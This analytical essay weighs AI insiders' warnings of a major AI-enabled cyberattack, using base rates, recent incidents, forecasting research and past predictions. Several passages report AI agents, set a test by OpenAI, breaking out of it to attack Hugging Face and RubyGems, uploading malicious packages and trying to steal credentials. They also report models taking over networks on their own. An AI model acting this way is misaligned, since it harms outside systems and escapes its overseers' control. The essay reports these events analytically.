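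Counting lost services also raises the odds. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million subscribers lost phone and internet service, many for more than a day. The day-long payment failure after the 2024 attack on India's C-Edge may have affected more than a million people. With NotPetya, that makes perhaps three attacks in ten years at the $10 billion level, or a 26 per cent chance per year. None of them took place in the United States, though, and an American executive worried about a public revolt probably doesn't mean an outage in Ukraine.

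### Turning long forecasts into yearly ones

To compare a forecast for several years with the October report, we have to convert it to a yearly chance. The MIT panel gave a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe by September 2030, a period of about five years, which leaves a 79 per cent chance of avoiding one. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance of avoiding a catastrophe is the fifth root of 0.79, or 95.4 per cent, so the chance of one is 4.6 per cent a year. The panel's lower figure of 12 per cent, with mitigation, comes to 2.5 per cent a year.

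Both figures are for an event far worse than NotPetya, but they are still far below the confidence insiders expressed in the October report.

The LEAP experts' forecasts imply about a 4 per cent chance per year of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Their forecasts for 2031, 2035 and 2050 all give nearly the same annual figure. The forecasts therefore fit a constant risk over 24 years, which is odd for a technology that changes every few months. Some of the experts may have spread their probability evenly over the period.

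Traders in a play-money prediction market gave a 25 per cent chance of a $1 billion AI incident by the end of 2026 and a 45 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Those figures imply a 27 per cent chance of one during 2027 if none has happened before then.

### How far to trust the rate

One event is not enough to estimate a rate precisely. If a decade produced one $10 billion attack, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 400 years to more than one every two years. That is a yearly chance of 0.25 to 43 per cent, a range that includes Bridgewater's figure even without any contribution from AI. If the chance had been one in three every year, about four attacks would have been expected over the decade, with a 9 per cent chance of one or none. An even chance every year is much less consistent with the record, because it would have produced one attack or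 none less than 1 per cent of the time.

Luck also shaped the attacks that did happen. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which a researcher triggered seven hours into the attack by registering a web address. NotPetya's creators built it to hit Ukraine, and the damage elsewhere was a side effect. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, and recovered because a power cut in Ghana had happened to disconnect one backup machine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two worms could have done around $100 billion of damage with modest changes to their code. With slightly worse luck, the record would contain two attacks far above $10 billion, which would raise the base rate.

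The possibility of a $100 billion attack is hard to dismiss. No attack since at least 1998 has caused that much damage, but 28 years without one rules out only a yearly chance above about 10 per cent. Reuters' *Coordinated cyber attack could cause up to $193 billion worth of damage* (2019) describes an insurance scenario in which a malicious email leads to losses of between $85 billion and $193 billion. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* summarises a study in which experts said they would not be surprised by another WannaCry or NotPetya. They would be shocked by malware that infected a quarter of the world's computers, but thought it possible.

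A constant rate is a poor assumption when attackers' abilities are changing quickly. Halstead and Righetti say the main obstacle to a destructive worm is the elite exploit it needs to spread. In a preliminary count made with the help of an AI model, they found about one such exploit a year in real attacks between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025. NotPetya and WannaCry both appeared within about two months of a leak of such exploits from the US National Security Agency. An open-weight model that could write these exploits would give attackers a continuing supply of them.

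The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey put the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 at 41 per cent with AI help of that kind, and the median superforecaster put it at 15 per cent. Dividing these figures by the increases respondents reported gives about 12 and 5 per cent without that help, very close to the historical rate. The survey covered only worms, so counting other $10 billion attacks, such as one on a payments company, would raise the estimates somewhat. But the survey also assumed a freely available model with no safeguards, and as of December nobody has shown that one this capable exists.

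The risk could also fall. Hobbyists regularly launched huge worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made such attacks too difficult for most of them. Modern security software notices when a computer suddenly starts contacting thousands of others, which would have slowed both worms of 2017. Halstead and Righetti expect new models to raise the risk most in the first two weeks to three months after release, before users have installed the patches. If so, the risk rises in bursts that a yearly average doesn't show. The MIT panel's 21 per cent is consistent with a steady 4.6 per cent a year, but also with a chance that grows from about 2 per cent in the first year to 8 per cent in the last.

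A 20 per cent or so chance of an attack causing more than $10 billion in losses by October 2027 seems reasonable, assuming AI has slightly more than doubled the old rate of such attacks. This is a guess. Someone who expects a strong open-weight model by spring could defend 35 per cent, but nothing in the record supports 90 per cent.

### Attacks since 9 October 2026

| Attack | Level reached | Did attackers use AI? | Was AI necessary? |
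|---|---|---|---|
| French refrigerators, from 11 October | None | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| ConnectWise, October | None known | Yes | Unknown |
| European Commission, detected 22 October | None | Yes, according to the Commission | Unknown |
| Binance, 29 October | $1 billion | Yes, in one step | Unknown |
| British welfare department, November | None known | Yes, according to the prime minister | Unknown |
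| Canadian government, November | None known | Apparently | Unknown |

The Binance theft passes the $1 billion level on the loose test, even after subtracting the money that the exchange froze or intercepted. Whether it passes the $10 billion level depends on whether a cryptocurrency exchange counts as a bank. Binance stopped withdrawals for about two days and must have more than a million customers, so anyone who counts it as a bank could argue that the forecast has already come true. Under the criteria above, it is not a bank, because its customers could still pay for food and rent from an ordinary account. If the forecast means a window that opens in April 2027, the theft came too early to count.

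The European Commission has published no loss figure, and a ten-day interruption to staff timesheets is nowhere near any of the levels.

The newest cases became public on 30 November. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI tools. On 25 November, the foreign ministry found a breach in the system that issues export permits. It shut the system down and restored it three days later. The Canadian Press' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Mark Carney as saying that the attackers compromised "some data", and adds that the defence ministry took a recruitment website offline.

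On the same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said AI tools had enabled an attack that took some services offline at the department that handles welfare and pensions. This may be the most serious of the government cases, because millions of people live on the department's payments. The Canadian and American accounts mention no missed payments. Canada did not link its case to the British or European ones.

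The attacks on refrigerators have spread beyond France. The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026) also lists Sweden, Belgium and Italy, and Industrial Cyber Brief's *Week of outages, plus real attacks on refrigeration controllers* (2026) counts eight other European countries. The losses are probably still well below $1 billion, since one shop owner estimated that the first French wave caused losses in the tens of millions of euros.

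Two American cases in October affected utilities' billing but not the supply of electricity or water. An intrusion at a Colorado electricity cooperative disrupted billing and telephones, and a ransomware gang claimed to have stolen data (Topping, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*, 2026). A suspected attack on CUSI, which handles bill payments for utilities in several states, left some customers paying by cash or cheque (Topping, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*, 2026).

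No attack at the $10 billion level had occurred by 6 December, 58 days into the forecast's year, which is weak evidence against the insiders. If the rate of attacks is constant, a one-in-three chance for the whole year falls to 29 per cent for the rest of it, and the historical 9.5 per cent chance falls to 8 per cent.

### The November outages

In five days in November, three large American systems failed without any known attack.

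Microsoft's email service went down worldwide on 12 November for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) traces the failure to a July update to the servers that direct traffic. The update contained a bug that did no harm until the load on those servers rose. Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, then moved its traffic onto the same servers. About 14 per cent of their capacity was already offline for unrelated reasons, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). As servers failed, their traffic moved to healthy ones and overloaded those too, because a mechanism meant to contain the problem did not work. British hospitals cancelled some operations. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

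The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports the explanation that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in Arkansas and didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a defect. The installation sent a flood of traffic through a backup copper line. Older equipment became unstable, and the problem spread to 17 of the 22 regional control centres. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radar and radio kept working, so controllers could land the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air. L3Harris blames incompatible routers,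 and the transportation secretary has asked for an independent investigation.

On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, slowed payments for most of the day. Customers of other banks noticed the delays when they sent money to or from Chase, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that Chase was posting transactions normally again by about 6.30 p.m. An FBI official traced the fault to software the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, which cites Fox Business.

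Even if hackers had caused all three, none would clearly have reached the $10 billion level. Microsoft's outage came closest in cost, but email is not one of the four essential services. The Chase and FAA failures ended within hours. An attack could therefore dominate the news for a week and still be smaller than the one the executives described.

The published causes do not support VandeHei and Allen's statement that most of these failures seemed to come from efforts to secure systems. Microsoft was adding capacity and the FAA was replacing old telephone lines. Chase has not said what its new software was for, so it could have been a security fix, but nobody has reported that it was. VandeHei and Allen may know more from their private conversations, or they may have applied a plausible general pattern to the week's news. All three failures followed a recent change to a complicated system.

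Canada is a better example of the pattern. Carney said that governments now have to install patches so quickly that the work "often leads to some denial of service or suspension of services". The Canadian government warned that more public websites might go offline while it installed them. If a million people lose a service this way, anyone scoring the October forecast will have to find out whether hackers had got in first, even though the people affected may not know or much care.

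## How much weight do warnings from AI insiders deserve?

Warnings from AI insiders deserve a lot of weight on what AI models will soon be able to do, and much less on whether or when anyone will use that ability for a major attack. Insiders see new models early, but few of them have special knowledge of power grids or of hostile governments' plans. Amodei's best-known prediction with a date came true at his own company up to a year late. Sceptics in 2025 were less accurate about what AI agents would soon do, although the damage so far is closer to what they expected.

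### What insiders know

People who work at AI companies use new models before anyone else does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of September 2026 puts their head start at weeks for finished models and months for early training data on future ones. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic polled 130 research employees about working with Mythos Preview, which it released to selected companies in April. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median employee claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Even a month's head start is useful when a forecast covers only six to 12 months.

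Some warnings also go against the speaker's interests. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Coxon as saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to more fear in private. Two research leads who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger. Days later Amodei called for government regulation of his own industry, and President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

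But Coxon was talking about human extinction, not about a cyberattack by October 2027. A researcher can sincerely fear extinction and know very little about the risk of such an attack. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against false stories about Coxon's career and accepted that, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could testify to what people there think. Marcus added that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise.

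The insiders in the October report have the same limits. Someone who trains models knows how well they find software flaws, but may not know how quickly a utility's crew can close circuit breakers by hand or what would make China use its access to American networks. Because Curi doesn't name the insiders, readers can't hold them to the forecast later or check whether any of them has worked on infrastructure.

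Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". Her complaint is fair for much of the coverage of extinction risk, but less fair for Axios' coverage of the botnet warning, because Sabin asked outside security specialists and several of them doubted the warning.

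### Do they gain from frightening people?

Investors who believe AI is extremely powerful and dangerous may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely, and fund those companies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* calls this an effective fundraising message and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. An earlier example is GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, which OpenAI held back in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous. OpenAI later released it and no harm followed, as The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls.

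In June 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic both filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, Marcus said their talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* also reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, thinks Anthropic spreads fear to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Michael Burry have argued much the same. Burry wrote in September that a slowdown would make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, according to Vice's *Why One of AI's Biggest CEOs Is Suddenly Asking the Industry*.

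These theories explain a chief executive's call for regulation better than they explain a resignation. They are also hard to reconcile with the public's reaction, because warnings meant as marketing could get the product banned. Only 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll, and several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban it. The executives in the October report were planning for that kind of anger.

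Warnings are more directly tied to sales for security companies. In September 2025 John Watters, a former top executive at Google's Mandiant, told Axios that an untraceable attack run entirely by an AI agent was months away, and that security companies were developing a new line of products in response. OpenAI signed the August 2026 letter warning that organisations had "months" to prepare, and now offers GPT-6 Cyber to customers who want to find flaws in their own systems.

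A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Much of what happened in the summer of 2026 came out in ways that embarrassed the companies. Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that OpenAI later confirmed its agents had also hit RubyGems, the code repository. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

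Marcus's criticism is also weaker evidence against the October forecast than it may appear. He disputes predictions of extinction by 2030 and questions the companies' motives, but he accepts that AI poses "many real risks", and he told CBS News that agents might cut off an area by hacking a power station.

### Amodei's 90 per cent

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in "three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. The six-month deadline for the 90 per cent prediction fell in September 2025. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, so the most generous test is Anthropic's own code.

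Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked Amodei's prediction about seven months after he made it. It estimated that AI wrote around 50 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, and 90 per cent on a minority of teams. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, put the figure for the whole company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026).

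Anthropic's official figures came later and were lower. The company reported more than 80 per cent for May 2026 and, in its stock market filing, more than 90 per cent for September, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or specify how much of the code was used without human changes.

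| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's filing |

Amodei was therefore right about his own company, but it took roughly 15 to 18 months instead of three to six. For the rest of the industry, the prediction still hasn't come true. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) found that AI wrote an average of 51.9 per cent of code at more than 400 companies in the second quarter of 2026, based on developers' own estimates. Google's figure is 75 per cent of new code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Fortune reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the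 prediction in January 2026, but gave the deadline as six to nine months, which made Amodei look more accurate than he was.

Anyone who dismissed the prediction as hype in 2025 was wrong about something important, because AI's share of Anthropic's code went from almost nothing to nearly everything in about a year and a half. But timing matters a great deal to a forecast of six to 12 months. If the attack took three times as long as forecast in October, it would come between April 2028 and October 2029. One prediction is too few to justify tripling every forecast. The cases also differ because Anthropic could raise AI's share of its code by getting its own staff to use Claude more, but it has no say in when a criminal or a foreign government attacks a bank.

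Redwood Research concluded that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve little trust and that Anthropic's precise written statements deserve more. The forecast in the October report is very far from a precise written statement.

### The sceptics of 2025

Transformer quoted doubters in October 2025. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, said "We are far from a standalone AI model" that could act on its own without a person giving it a purpose. Schneier, the security technologist, said "I'm not worried", although he also called the next few years "kind of scary" and expected AI to get better at attacks.

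About nine months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who said the models had needed hours for work that would take a human hacker weeks. OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen announced on 2 September that Anthropic's Mythos 5 could take over a production-grade company network by itself. Jánošík could reply that people had given OpenAI's agents the purpose of passing a test. His claim would then be literally true, even though nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

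The sceptics were also working from old information. When Transformer published its article, Chinese hackers had already used Claude for most of the work in their espionage campaign. Anthropic knew about the campaign, but the public didn't learn of it until November. That delay is probably the best argument for listening to insiders.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, made a similar misjudgment about Mythos. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he noted that it scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, and saw "solid incremental progress". But Mythos Preview could take over AISI's simulated company network, which Opus 4.6 had never managed. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quoted a claim that the predictions of AI "doomers" had been "nearly without exception, wrong". He wrote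 that before the summer in which agents broke out of their developers' tests, much as the "doomers" had feared.

The warnings have been more accurate about what AI can do than about the harm it would cause. Sabin (2025), in *Axios AM Deep Dive*, wrote that hackers were "on the verge" of fully automated attacks that could halt factories, knock hospitals offline or control power grids. In March 2026 an unnamed source told Axios that a large-scale attack might come that year, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks*. By early December hackers could largely automate attacks, but the blackouts had not happened. Halstead's argument that cyberattacks have rarely done enormous damage has held up much better over the year than his doubts about what AI could do.

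### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Predictions of a catastrophic cyberattack are older than today's AI. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave the best-known version on 11 October 2012, when he told business executives in New York that the country could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He described hackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating cities' water and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country.

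Fourteen years later, nobody has done anything like that to the United States. The closest case was probably in May 2021, when ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office network. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations along the East Coast ran out of fuel.

Panetta was an insider in a stronger sense than Curi's sources, because he could read secret intelligence on what other countries' hackers were doing. He was broadly right about their abilities, as the Ukrainian blackouts and Volt Typhoon's years inside American utilities later showed. But foreign governments mostly decided against using those abilities to cause blackouts. AI insiders have the same blind spot about intentions, because they can't learn from early access to a model what its future users will want.

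The absence of such an attack is not enough reason to ignore the people who have warned of one since 1991. If the chance of an attack were 5 per cent a year, the chance of 14 years without one would be 49 per cent (0.95 to the power of 14). At 20 per cent a year, it would be about 4 per cent. The 14 quiet years since 2012 are therefore strong evidence against the view that an attack was imminent then, but hardly any evidence against the view that it was a serious long-term risk. Panetta gave no date or probability, so nobody can tell which view he held. In February 2026 he was still warning Axios about attackers who cut off the power.

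### How well do experts forecast?

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results for 284 experts and more than 80,000 forecasts. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or no change. The experts did little better than if they had given each outcome an equal chance, and they were less accurate than simple rules that extended existing trends. Outcomes they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. Experts whom the media often consulted were, if anything, less accurate than the others.

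Some people do much better. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later ran large forecasting tournaments and identified the most accurate participants, the superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* summarises a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Three hundred days falls within the insiders' six to 12 months, so forecasting that far ahead is possible, but the skill is unusual.

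Superforecasters have struggled to predict AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks to humanity and try to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Four were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

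This supports the insiders somewhat, since people closer to AI were less surprised by it. But the experts were also too cautious, and the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these short-term questions and people's estimates of long-term catastrophe. So a researcher who correctly predicted AI's progress at mathematics has not shown much skill at predicting disasters.

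The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million. The green technology questions were about building physical plants, while the AI questions were about test scores. A cyberattack that cuts off a city depends on both software and physical equipment, so the two errors might partly cancel out, though 38 questions aren't enough to show that.

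Larger groups can be well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about one million settled forecasts on four platforms found that they were broadly well calibrated across 12 subject areas, but systematically biased in some high-stakes ones.

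None of these checks would work on the October report, because they all need probabilities. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. If there is no attack, an insider who privately thought it 55 per cent likely scores 0.30, while one who thought it 95 per cent likely scores 0.90. The phrase "expected a major event" fits both insiders. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who oversaw their report, asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

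Some insiders distrust such numbers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone who gives a figure like that is "really just making a wild guess". But people can still learn from a numerical guess if it turns out to be badly wrong. Numbers also make it easier to see disagreement among people who could all agree that they are worried. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent to 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

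### When many insiders share a source

Ten people who reach the same conclusion from separate evidence are much more convincing than ten who read the same essay. Suppose the chance of a major attack within a year is 10 per cent before anyone gives a warning, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an insider gives a warning 60 per cent of the time when an attack is coming and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. Each independent warning then doubles the odds, because a warning is twice as likely when an attack is coming.

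| Who warns | Odds of an attack | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One insider | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Five insiders with separate evidence | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| Five insiders repeating the same essay | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Five insiders with separate evidence, while five others give no warning | About 2 to 9 | 18% |

The bottom row matters because Curi wrote "many" without saying how many insiders disagreed. The lack of a warning from an insider is also evidence, and in this example five insiders who give no warning almost offset four of the five warnings.

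Insiders' warnings are only partly independent of one another. Insiders work on different models at rival companies, so they don't all have the same evidence. But they had all heard about the Hugging Face attack, and many have probably read Amodei's essay, which contains the phrase "six to 12 months". The Axios column on insiders describes a typical Anthropic employee who spends nights and weekends talking with "similar AI obsessives". Amodei said in March 2025 that people who shared his expectations were "very concentrated in Silicon Valley", and conceded that he might be "high on my own supply".

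If 50 engineers have all watched the same unreleased model break into a test network, they have learned something real, but their warnings amount to one piece of evidence rather than 50. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which works when some people guess too high and others too low. Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in 2022, so combining their forecasts couldn't correct the error.

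Summaries can also make experts seem to agree when they don't. Axios (2026) interviewed seven former officials and security experts, and two days after publishing the interviews it wrote that they agreed "a major AI-enabled cyberattack is coming". But one of them, Jen Easterly, had expected only gradual change.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A predicted disaster can fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would malfunction at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The repairs fixed real faults, but countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests that the danger was also smaller than programmers had warned.

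Something similar may be happening now. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview, which found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. An attacker might have used one of them to break into a payments network. If no major cyberattack has happened by the end of October 2027, the insiders will be able to say that their warnings prevented one, and they may be partly right.

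But this excuse could be made for every failed forecast. Panetta used his 2012 speech to press Congress for a cybersecurity bill, and the Senate blocked it a month later. President Obama then ordered the creation of voluntary standards, which were much weaker than the bill. Some American water systems still had default passwords in 2026. The defences Panetta wanted were mostly not put in place, so they can't be much of the reason the attack he warned of didn't happen.

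The insiders also knew that companies would respond to the danger, because many insiders were working on the response. A 12-month forecast should already allow for defences the forecaster can foresee. If the predicted attack doesn't happen, the companies' response would excuse the error only if it was surprisingly strong.

Such a reaction would leave evidence. Investigators would find that defenders had stopped attackers partway into banks or utilities, as security software did at the Polish heating plant in 2025. Organisations that ignored the warnings would suffer much more than similar ones that had prepared. If neither happens, the simpler explanation is that the forecast was wrong.

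Forecasters can avoid most of this argument by estimating each risk in advance both with and without mitigation, as the MIT panel did. If an insider had told Axios that the chance of a major cyberattack was 50 per cent if nobody patched and 15 per cent if most companies did, readers would have had something to check whatever happened that year.
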